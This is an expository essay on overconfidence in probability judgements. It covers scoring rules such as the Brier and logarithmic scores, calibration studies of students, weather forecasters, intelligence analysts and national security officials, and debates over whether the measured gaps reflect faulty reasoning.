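# Overconfidence and Point Probabilities: How Well People Judge Chances When They Know Little

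## What a stated probability means and how it can be wrong

Weather forecasters state the chance of rain, and election analysts state the chance that a candidate will win. Overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of such judgements than one's accuracy justifies. Psychologists and statisticians have both written a lot about it, often with different things in mind. Two recurring questions are whether people are worse at judging chances than they think, and whether giving one exact number for a poorly known outcome adds to the error.

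Experiments can answer much of the question about judgement. The question about single numbers is harder to answer, because people who argue about it often disagree about what the number meant.

### What the number stands for

Philosophers mostly read a stated probability as a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. For example, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology*.

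A credence need not match any frequency in the world, and for many claims no such frequency exists. On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the New York Times 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. In *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, the statisticians Crane and Martin (2017) asked what the 72% could refer to. It was Clinton's share of wins in many runs of a mathematical model. It was not a frequency like the share of heads in a thousand real tosses, because the election could not be held many times. Crane and Martin propose a more cautious reading, on which only very small probabilities need a meaning. A less drastic response is to treat 72% as a recommended credence, and then check whether people who follow such recommendations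 are right about as often as they expect to be.

People can state a credence in several forms. A *point probability* is a single number for a claim, such as 70% for rain tomorrow. For a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, people usually give an *interval*, which is two numbers with a stated chance that the truth lies between them. A *full distribution* spreads probability over every possible value. The psychologists Prims and Moore (2017) collected both intervals and distributions in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. For the low end of an interval, they asked for a number with only a 5% chance that the truth was at or below it. For a distribution, they had people guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs and then give the probability that they had earned each possible score, from zero to ten. Someone who put 50% on a score of 8 and 50% on 9 had an expected score of 8.5.

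(Confusingly, writers also use "interval" for a range of probabilities, as in "somewhere between 20% and 40% for rain". That is a different thing. A claim that is either true or false has only two outcomes to spread the probability over, so a point probability already is the full distribution: 70% for rain leaves 30% for no rain. Anyone who wants to put a range in place of the 70% has to explain what it is a range of, and the proposals differ a good deal on this.)

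The step from 70% to 30% relies on *additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1. The usual defence of this rule uses bets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If credences are fair prices, she will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she is certain to lose 5 dollars. One can object that some people hate betting and would refuse both tickets, or that losing money is a practical fault rather than a fault in one's beliefs. A second defence, discussed below, relies on a way of scoring accuracy instead of on money. Some proposals for representing ignorance deliberately drop additivity.

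The same probability can also describe two kinds of uncertainty. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* describes an exercise in which a questioner asks people for the chance that a fair coin will land heads. Before the toss, they readily say 50–50. The questioner then tosses the coin, covers it before anyone has looked, and asks again. People pause, then reluctantly give the same answer. When the questioner peeks at the coin and asks a third time, they mumble 50–50 again. Before the toss, the uncertainty was *aleatory*, meaning that it came from real variation in the process, as with repeated throws of a die. After the toss, it was *epistemic*, meaning that people lacked knowledge about something already settled. Once the questioner has peeked, their credence in heads is 0 or 1 while everyone else's is still 0.5, and nobody has made a mistake. The philosopher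 Ian Hacking called probability "Janus-faced" because of this double use, a phrase discussed in Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*.

Most questions that people care about involve both kinds of uncertainty. A week before an election, some voters have yet to make up their minds, but whether the polls are missing one candidate's supporters is already settled, though unknown. Probabilities also differ in their *weight of evidence*, the amount of evidence they rest on. A 50% for a well-tested coin has more weight than a 50% for a claim that nobody has looked into, and the dispute over single-number probabilities is largely about that difference.

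### Why one outcome settles so little

Clinton's loss does not show that FiveThirtyEight's 72% was wrong, since events with a 28% chance happen more than a quarter of the time. It is real evidence against Princeton's 99%, because Donald Trump's win had a 1% chance under that forecast and was 28 times likelier under FiveThirtyEight's. The loss does not show that 72% was right, since a forecast of 55% for Clinton would have given Trump's win a still higher probability. A single outcome can therefore be strong evidence against a near-certain forecast, but it is very weak evidence about one in the middle of the scale.

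A run of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, meaning that the claims someone puts at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a run is needed for presidential elections under generous assumptions. They compared an oracle who correctly gives the favourite an 89% chance in every election with a pundit who flips a coin. It would take seven elections, or 28 years, for the oracle to have a better than 95% chance of being ahead. Against a rival with 85% skill, it would take 2,588 years.

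Fifty states vote in each election, and one might hope for fifty tests at a time. But the errors run together, because polls that miss a candidate's supporters in one state tend to miss them in the next. Suppose that a forecaster calls $N$ states in each of $T$ elections, that each call has variance $\sigma^2$, and that calls within one election have correlation $\rho$. Grimmer and his colleagues give the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy as

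$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N\,T} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

Adding states shrinks only the left-hand term, and shrinking $\sigma^2\rho/T$ requires more elections. Quiz questions on unrelated facts mostly avoid this problem, which makes them convenient for measuring calibration.

### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing only the *base rate*, the overall frequency of an event. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of all days, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second is stating the base rate, which anyone could work out from old weather records.

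Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can even guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. The method involves choosing forecasts partly at random and, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out, requires no knowledge of the process behind the outcomes.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, found the same weakness when the forecasts were full distributions. They simulated 10,000 rounds with four forecasters. One was ideal and knew the current state of affairs, one always issued the same broad long-run distribution, and two had built-in biases. All four did well on a standard check of calibration, with nearly the same results. They advise looking for *sharpness*, meaning distributions concentrated on few values, but only among calibrated forecasters, since a person could look sharp just by being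 too sure.

### Scoring a forecaster

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a single score for all of this, and one that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he complained that existing systems tempted them to hedge, that is, to forecast something other than what they expected. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. With $p_i$ for the probability of claim $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false,

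$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are exactly double those on the scale from 0 to 1. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts score about 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale, whereas saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

The main alternative is the *logarithmic score*, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

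$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Squaring the difference gives a forecaster a reason to state the probability she believes. Suppose her credence in a claim is $q$ and she states $p$. Her expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so she gets the best expected score by stating $p = q$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call rules with this property *strictly proper* in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but the unsquared gap between $p$ and $y$ is not, because a person who is 60% sure gets the best expected score by saying 100%.

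If someone assigns a 90% probability to each of ten claims and six turn out to be true, the error is 0.1 for each true claim and 0.9 for each false one. The Brier score is therefore (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The table compares this score with the scores for other probabilities the person could have stated for all ten claims.

| Probability stated for each claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Average unsquared gap |
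|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Answering 50% to every claim, as someone who knew nothing might, scores much better than this person's 90% answers and nearly as well as 60%, the best constant answer. Getting six out of ten right is better than chance, so this person did know something, but overconfidence made their score worse than that of someone who knew nothing. Using the unsquared gap would rank the most overconfident answer first, which is a good reason not to use it. Someone who really was right nine times in ten would score 0.09. If the ten claims are unrelated, that person would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty tries, so even ten claims can give evidence of overconfidence when the stated probabilities are high.

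Foster and Hart show that a Brier score, such as the 0.33 here, is always the sum of a *calibration* term and a *refinement* term. The calibration term is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the frequency that went with it, here (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The refinement term is the variation in outcomes among claims that got the same number, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it reflects how much the forecaster knows. In the place where it rains on odd days, a forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one is badly calibrated, yet scores 0.0625, which is better than the 0.25 of a calibrated colleague who always says 50%.

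Refinement is hard to improve without learning more about the subject, but forecasters can improve their calibration just by changing the numbers they give. Foster and Hart prove that, over a long run, forecasters can become calibrated by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when they used that number. A person whose 90% claims have come true 60% of the time would say 60% instead. This requires a record of past forecasts, which few people keep.

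The Brier and logarithmic scores do not always agree on which forecaster is better. Suppose nine of ten claims are true. A forecaster who says 99% for all ten gets a Brier score of 0.098, and one who says 75% gets 0.113. Lower is better, so the bolder forecaster wins. Their logarithmic scores are 0.47 and 0.40, so the more cautious forecaster wins. The scores disagree because of the one false claim. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero, while the Brier penalty for one claim cannot exceed 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they advise choosing the rule to suit the application. The logarithmic score is the better choice where false certainty would be disastrous.

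Scoring also provides a defence of additivity that doesn't depend on bets. The person with credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation has a total squared error of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Someone with credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, has totals of 0.1513 and 1.0513. The additive pair is therefore slightly more accurate whether or not the claim is true.

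### Three things called overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence in the psychological literature. *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did: a student believes he got five out of ten answers right but got three. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against others: a student thinks she got the best score in the class, but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being surer of one's beliefs than their accuracy justifies. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group is overprecise, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

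The same person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. Prims and Moore describe someone who is sure of having scored below 60% and come last, but who in fact scored 75% and finished around the middle. This person shows underestimation, underplacement and overprecision. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Overprecision is more consistent. In the studies they reviewed, changing how the question was asked made it larger or smaller but did not turn it into underprecision.

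Most of the evidence cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. The usual experiment asks people a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asks how sure they are of their answer. Someone who is too sure has both overestimated their chance of having answered correctly and been too certain about what absinthe is. This is a serious defect for a psychologist trying to explain the error, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to take a stated 90% at face value.

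Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that applies to stated probabilities, and from here on "overconfidence" refers only to it. An overconfident person states probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, whether that makes them too low or too high. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, so giving a claim 90% means giving its denial 10%. A person who gives ten claims 10% each and sees four come true also scores 0.33.

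## How stated probabilities compare with what happens

From the 1960s on, psychologists tested calibration mostly with general-knowledge questions, because they could check the answers immediately. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early work and found that weather forecasters did well, but nearly everyone else was overconfident on most tasks. People were too sure on hard questions and often not sure enough on easy ones, as they are when estimating their own test scores.

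In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the answers people were surest of. Some subjects gave odds of a million to one that they were right. Such answers should be wrong about once in a million times, but these were often wrong.

People did especially badly when they had to give a range for a quantity. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1969 draft that other researchers cited for years, Alpert and Raiffa worked mainly with students at Harvard Business School. One group gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time, 1% at each end, but missed 46% of the time. A second group set limits of one in a thousand at each end, so their ranges should have missed 0.2% of the time, but they missed 40% of the time. A third group gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and the truth was still outside their ranges 47% of the time.

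Alpert and Raiffa then showed three more groups how they had done on ten questions and urged them to spread out their extreme values. On ten new questions, misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in the third. Even 9% is more than four times the 2% that the students were aiming for.

Good advice could also backfire. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Hession and McCarthy urged graduate students to check that their middle ranges really had a 50% chance of containing the truth. Most of the students who then adjusted their ranges made them narrower. Another experimenter, Brown, gave his subjects relevant past data with each question, such as eight years of consumer prices for a question about the next price figure. Their 98% ranges still missed the truth 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if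 they had used the lowest and highest past values as the ends of their ranges.

These results on ranges are the most famous in the field, but people are probably better at judging the probability of a single claim than the results suggest. When Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked people for 98% ranges, 34% of the true values fell outside them. When they instead named a value and asked for the probability that the true value exceeded it (for example, that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973), only 5% of the true values fell outside the ranges implied by the answers.

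### A survey of 1,894 national security officials

National security officials, unlike students, have a special reason to be good at judging probabilities, because they assess uncertain claims for a living and their mistakes harm other people. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 of these officials at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023, collecting far more data on them than anyone had before. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries, and about three quarters were serving in the armed forces. In most cohorts, more than 90% of the officials took part, which is unusual for a survey of people this senior.

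Each official gave the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman used more than 250 questions and collected 63,130 judgements, most of them in percentages.

Claims that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and claims they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and the degree of overconfidence was similar for soldiers and civilians and for men and women.

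Their mean Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by always answering 50%. Sixteen percent did worse than the average score from picking percentages at random. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by stating less certainty on every question.

The officials knew something, since the claims they put at 90% were true more often than the ones they put at 10%. But they knew much less than a figure like 90% suggests. Their 90% answers earned an average Brier score of about 0.354. If they had said 57% for those claims, they would have scored 0.245, barely better than the 0.250 they would have earned by saying 50%. So even after correcting for overconfidence, an official's "90%" was of very little use to anyone who had to act on it. The 10% answers were more useful. They scored 0.266 as stated, and would have scored 0.218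 if the officials had said 32%. Within each cohort, the people who gave the most extreme answers also tended to have the worst scores.

### Three experiments inside the survey

The officials' 90% estimates were off by 33 percentage points and their 10% estimates by 22, so they seemed too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. But the wording could have caused this pattern if Friedman had happened to write more false statements than true ones. To find out, he wrote some questions in two opposite versions. Half of the officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more.

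By additivity, the two groups' average answers should sum to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. On average they summed to 110%, and the sum was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. (Different people answered each version, so this doesn't prove that any one official held inconsistent beliefs.)

An excess of 10 points over two versions means that each answer leans towards "true" by about 5 points. As a rough check, subtracting 5 points from every answer leaves errors of 28 points for the 90% claims and 27 points for the 10% claims. The lean is therefore about the right size to explain why the errors were lopsided, but it explains very little of the overconfidence.

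The percentage format may also have distorted the answers, since intelligence officials mostly express probabilities in words. In four rounds of the survey, Friedman therefore had a random subset of officials choose from a list of phrases recommended by the US National Intelligence Council, running from "remote" to "almost certain". They gave 13,480 answers in this form. Claims they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and claims they called "remote" were true 12% of the time. The phrases have no exact meanings, so the gap can't be computed exactly, but officials who are wrong about a third of the time when they say "almost certain" are overconfident on any reading. Their "remote" answers were much better, which fits their tendency to believe statements.

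In the last experiment, Friedman gave 689 officials a short briefing before the questions and gave 643 others no briefing. The briefing included a graph of earlier participants' calibration, an explanation that they had been overconfident, and the finding that almost all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Those who read it had a mean Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not. Their answers were an average of 23 points from 50%, compared with 28 for the others, and this greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement.

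That is a large improvement for two minutes' reading, and Friedman is right to be encouraged. But the average briefed official's score of 0.274 was still worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day or until their next real decision.

### How far the survey carries

The officials answered quickly and without research, and little depended on the result. Friedman acknowledges that the survey measures intuition, not the work officials do when a decision matters. He argues that intuition is still important because first impressions anchor later analysis and leaders often decide in a hurry. That seems plausible, but the survey can't test it because it included no real decisions.

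Most of the questions were also about present facts. The officials were even more overconfident on the 2,546 answers that were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The forecasts may have been harder, so this doesn't establish that people are worse at judging the future, but it does make it unlikely that the main result depends on asking about facts. Psychologists also dispute how much of this kind of overconfidence comes from how researchers choose questions.

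Another comparison suggests that the officials' profession made little difference. A group of 775 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, took the same survey as one of the American cohorts and were about equally overconfident. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that asked people about world events for several years, did far better. The table gives the frequencies Friedman reports for all these groups.

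| Stated probability | True, officials | True, online respondents | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The Good Judgment Project used different questions, so the last column isn't a fair comparison between people. It mostly shows how much the conditions can matter.

### Forecasters with time and a reason to care

The Good Judgment Project was one of five research teams in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. The volunteers could do as much research as they liked, and most spent several hours a week on it. They could revise a forecast until the question closed. They saw their Brier scores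 and were ranked on leaderboards.

On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure that they had picked the right outcome, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The agency had tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance, so easy questions do not explain this result. As a question's closing date approached, confidence and accuracy both rose, with confidence always slightly higher.

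Overconfidence remained mainly at the top of the scale. In an analysis of the first two years, the source of the table's figure, forecasts of 95% came true about 85% of the time. Moore and colleagues, using all three years, put it at 90%. The volunteers gave 100% in nearly 8% of their forecasts, and those came true only 84% of the time, less often than the 95% forecasts. Overconfidence was worst in extreme forecasts that people made early, when a question still had most of its time to run.

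Professional analysts in Canada erred in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian government intelligence unit. The analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what would not, and their calibration was good too. Their errors came mostly from hedging more than their accuracy required. In an article for the magazine Policy Options, the researchers add that the analysts were even more underconfident on the harder forecasts, whereas people in laboratory studies are usually overconfident on hard questions.

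The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts by intelligence analysts, of which the researchers could turn 2,013 into numbers. They again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. They also tested whether the analysts did well mainly because they picked easy topics, such as whether a stable government will survive the month, and found no support for that explanation.

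Turning words into numbers is somewhat suspect, though. Suppose forecasts with the word "likely" come true 85% of the time. If the researchers take "likely" to mean 70%, the analysts look underconfident, but if they take it to mean 85%, the analysts look perfectly calibrated. So there is stronger evidence that the analysts could tell likely events from unlikely ones than that they were too cautious.

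The evidence on American intelligence is mixed. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of American agencies. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but later ones were better. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), by Stastny and Lehner, compared 99 forecasts from US analysts' reports with a prediction market, where people trade on what will happen. The analysts were overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others, and their calibration was poor overall. But they had written their forecasts in words, and the study built on a method in which readers assign the probabilities afterwards, so some of the poor calibration may come from how readers interpreted the words.

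Weather forecasters have the best reputation for judging chances, and they mostly deserve it. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for a range with a 75% chance of containing the next day's high temperature. These ranges should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other. Most of Alpert and Raiffa's students missed more often than this with ranges that should almost never have missed.

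Even so, meteorologists are not calibrated about everything. Staël von Holstein had 28 participants forecast average temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Ranges that should have held the true value 72% of the time held it half the time. Like Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, these participants were predicting the weather, but five-day totals may have been much less familiar to them than next-day forecasts, which forecasters make every working day and can check a day later. This is a guess, since the researchers also asked their questions differently in the two experiments.

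### What feedback does

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, lists expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers alongside weather forecasters as people who show little or no overconfidence. They make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, which gives them the record of past forecasts that people need to correct their probability estimates.

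It takes a long record of judgments to tell whether someone is well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 80% when she should say 70%, and 20% when she should say 35%. On a test of 100 questions, she could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. A general who plans one campaign every few years could not detect an error of that size from experience.

However, repetition and quick feedback are not enough to ensure better calibration. One of the experts in the 1976 review made 175 predictions of attendance at two local cinemas over more than a year, learning the true figure each time. His 50% ranges contained the true figure only 37% of the time, and he improved only in the first few days. Students playing a factory simulation game did not improve over its 17 simulated days, although their 98% ranges missed much less often for events one day away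 (7%) than for events three days away (32%). Moore and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who had scores and leaderboards, were no better calibrated after three tournament years than after one.

Telling people about the pattern in their errors seems to work better. The cinema expert learned how many people had turned up for each film, but no single result clearly showed him that his ranges were too narrow in general. Alpert and Raiffa's students got a report on how often their ranges had missed, and the briefed officials in Friedman's study read how often people like them had been wrong. Both groups improved immediately. An hour of training also reduced overconfidence in the Good Judgment Project.

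How well calibration training helps with other tasks is less clear. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people until they were better calibrated, then tested them on other kinds of probability task. The improvement carried over modestly to several of the tasks and not at all to two others.

The feedback explanation doesn't fit the Canadian analysts very well. Mandel and Barnes wrote that nobody had made a concerted effort to study the accuracy of a large set of intelligence forecasts, so the analysts had presumably never seen their own calibration scores. They did have time, knowledge of their region and a professional reason not to overstate things. Some scholars whom Friedman cites think intelligence work discourages analysts from taking risks, which would push them towards hedging. If so, they may have been reasonably calibrated partly because caution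 offset the usual overconfidence. The studies can't separate this effect from skill.

### Whether people know how overconfident they are

People have some idea which of their answers are unreliable, since their best guesses tend to be further from the truth when they give wider ranges. They are much worse at judging how unreliable those answers are.

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pitz asked six people to divide the possible values of each quantity into three ranges they considered equally likely to contain the true value. A few days later, he let them choose among bets on those ranges. The true value fell in the outer ranges more often than they had allowed, so anyone who realised that their middle range was too narrow would have bet on the outer ones. Instead, they strongly preferred to bet on the middle. Six people is a small sample, but their choices are hard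 to explain if they at all suspected that their middle ranges were too narrow.

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers rated their expertise on every question they answered, and Moore and colleagues found that these ratings also had little to do with accuracy or calibration. In the second year the volunteers ranked themselves against one another, and on average they placed themselves too low, as people usually do on hard tasks.

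Friedman's officials had rarely had a chance to learn how their stated probabilities compared with what happened. Every cohort told him that this kind of feedback was new to them, and some were surprised that anyone could collect it. Not everyone needs it, since about a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

This makes it hard to give general advice. Friedman suggests that people who think something is likely should treat the chances as closer to 60% than 90%, and should discount other people's confidence in the same way. That is good advice for quick answers like those in his survey. But it would make Canadian analysts less accurate, because they are already too cautious. It would also make the Good Judgment Project's volunteers less accurate, since their 80% forecasts came true 75% of the time.

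In a 1969 exercise, twice as many true values fell outside students' interquartile ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa didn't think it was enough to tell people "Spread out your interquartile ranges", because the errors varied so much from question to question and from person to person. Gelman (2025) quotes them in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, which describes a classroom version of their exercise.

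## Whether the measured gap shows faulty reasoning

Many psychologists conclude from results like these that people reason badly about uncertainty. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asks when that conclusion follows. He describes 200 people who were asked which of two American cities, such as Denver and Phoenix, has more people. On average they were 75% sure of their answers, but they got only 45% right.

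If only 60% of the claims that someone puts at 80% are true, he was wrong about how often he would be right. Dorst argues that this doesn't show that he used his evidence badly. A pupil whose teacher gave her an outdated textbook will be wrong about a lot of geography without having reasoned badly. Dorst also imagines an urn with 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin and tosses it ten times. Before the first toss, the right credence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the coin will land heads either ten times or never, so a perfectly rational person is sure to look badly calibrated.

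Dorst admits such cases are contrived, and thinks calibration is often good evidence about rationality. But he wants researchers to first work out how a rational person would score on their particular test. Psychologists have been arguing about that since the early 1990s.

### Hard questions and trick questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that, with two-choice questions, overconfidence changed to underconfidence at sets where people got about 75% right. A researcher can therefore get either result by choosing harder or easier questions.

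Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers had been doing this by accident. People answer such questions with rough clues, such as that a city with a famous football team is probably the larger one. These clues are usually right, and people may have a good idea of how often. But quiz writers like surprising facts, such as that Rome is farther north than New York, and the usual clues fail on those. The city questions in Dorst's example seem to have been of this kind, since people got only 45% right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

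The remedy is *representative sampling*, in which a researcher defines a natural class, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draws questions from it at random. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 35 sets of questions drawn this way with 95 sets that researchers had chosen in other ways. People's average confidence was 73% for both kinds of set. They got 72% of the random questions right but only 64% of the others, so they were overconfident by 1 and 9 percentage points respectively. The 1-point average was not the result of large errors cancelling out, because the gap in the random sets averaged only 3 points when its direction was ignored.

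Griffin and Tversky had already responded to results like this by arguing that the random questions were easier. In the 1991 study, people got 72% right on the city questions and 53% on general knowledge, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain why they were overconfident only about general knowledge. When Griffin and Tversky asked about American states, people were again overconfident on the hard topics, such as education levels, where they got 49% right.

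Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard sets, matched for difficulty. People got 65% right in both groups, but they were overconfident by 5 points on random questions and by 10 on selected ones. So the choice of questions explains about half of the gap on hard questions, and 5 points remain, give or take 2. Harvey (1997) also concluded that some overconfidence survives when researchers correct how they choose questions. Question choice can't explain why Friedman's officials gave answers that summed to 110% for opposite versions of the same statements.

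Juslin and colleagues think clear evidence of a reasoning bias would be overconfidence on easy questions as well as hard ones. They found no study with randomly drawn questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident. Their standard seems too demanding, because a bias that appeared only on hard questions would still be a bias, and it would matter to anyone who has to answer them. Their better argument is that much of what looks like bias on hard questions is random error.

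### Random error in the answers

Suppose that a woman has perfectly calibrated credences but is careless when she turns them into numbers. She judges 1,200 claims. Her credence is 30% for 400 of them, 50% for another 400 and 70% for the rest. Half the time she states her credence exactly. A quarter of the time she states a number 20 points too high, and a quarter of the time one 20 points too low. A researcher who compares her answers with the truth will find this:

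| Stated probability | Number of claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70% |
| 70% | 300 | 63% |
| 50% | 400 | 50% |
| 30% | 300 | 37% |
| 10% | 100 | 30% |

A person with perfect credences can look badly overconfident if she makes slips in reporting them, even if the slips go up as often as down. If her credence never reaches 90%, for example, every 90% answer she gives contains an upward slip.

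Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error in people's answers to explain why two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. Studies of how people revise their opinions had found them too cautious, while calibration studies had found them too sure. The opinion-revision studies started from the correct probability and looked at what people said, whereas the calibration studies started from what people said and looked at how often it was true. Random error can make the same answers look too cautious in the first analysis and too sure in the second.

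Error also biases answers at the ends of a scale. On a two-choice question, answers run from 50% to 100%, so someone who is guessing can only err upwards and someone who is certain can only err downwards. Using almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory, Juslin and colleagues estimated that the typical error was about 14 percentage points. That error alone would make people look overconfident by 6 points on questions where they got half right, and underconfident by 6 points where they got everything right.

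Luck in the questions adds to the hard-easy effect. Suppose four people each know enough to get 75% right and say they are 75% sure. On a short test, two happen to score 80% and two score 70%. The low scorers look overconfident and the high scorers underconfident, although all four judged their own knowledge correctly. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used half of the questions to measure how hard a topic was and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that a lucky score could not count twice. The effect in their data was then no longer significant. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the effect should appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases, which makes it nearly useless as evidence about how people think.

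Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's results for both problems. Before the corrections, the trend across all the randomly drawn sets implied 12 points of overconfidence on sets where people got half the questions right. After the corrections, the trend in their own data implied 3 points. But they had only 17 sets, and the margin of error includes both no hard-easy effect and one more than twice as strong as their estimate.

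Harvey objects that people who blame random error are using "overconfidence" for something different from what psychologists set out to explain. This seems right if the aim is to find a bias in how people think. But the careless woman's perfect credences are little help to someone who has to act on her stated 90%. The claims she gives 90% are true 70% of the time, and she would get better Brier scores by stating less extreme numbers. Random error also cannot produce a very large average gap, because most of the slips cancel out. In Dorst's city example, error of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated would account for only about 6 points of the 30-point gap.

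### Why a narrow range can be a good guess

Neither explanation accounts for much of the error in ranges, where the errors are largest. According to Moore and Healy, people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth less than half the time. Some philosophers think that people who give such ranges are doing something sensible, but they aren't doing what the experimenter asked.

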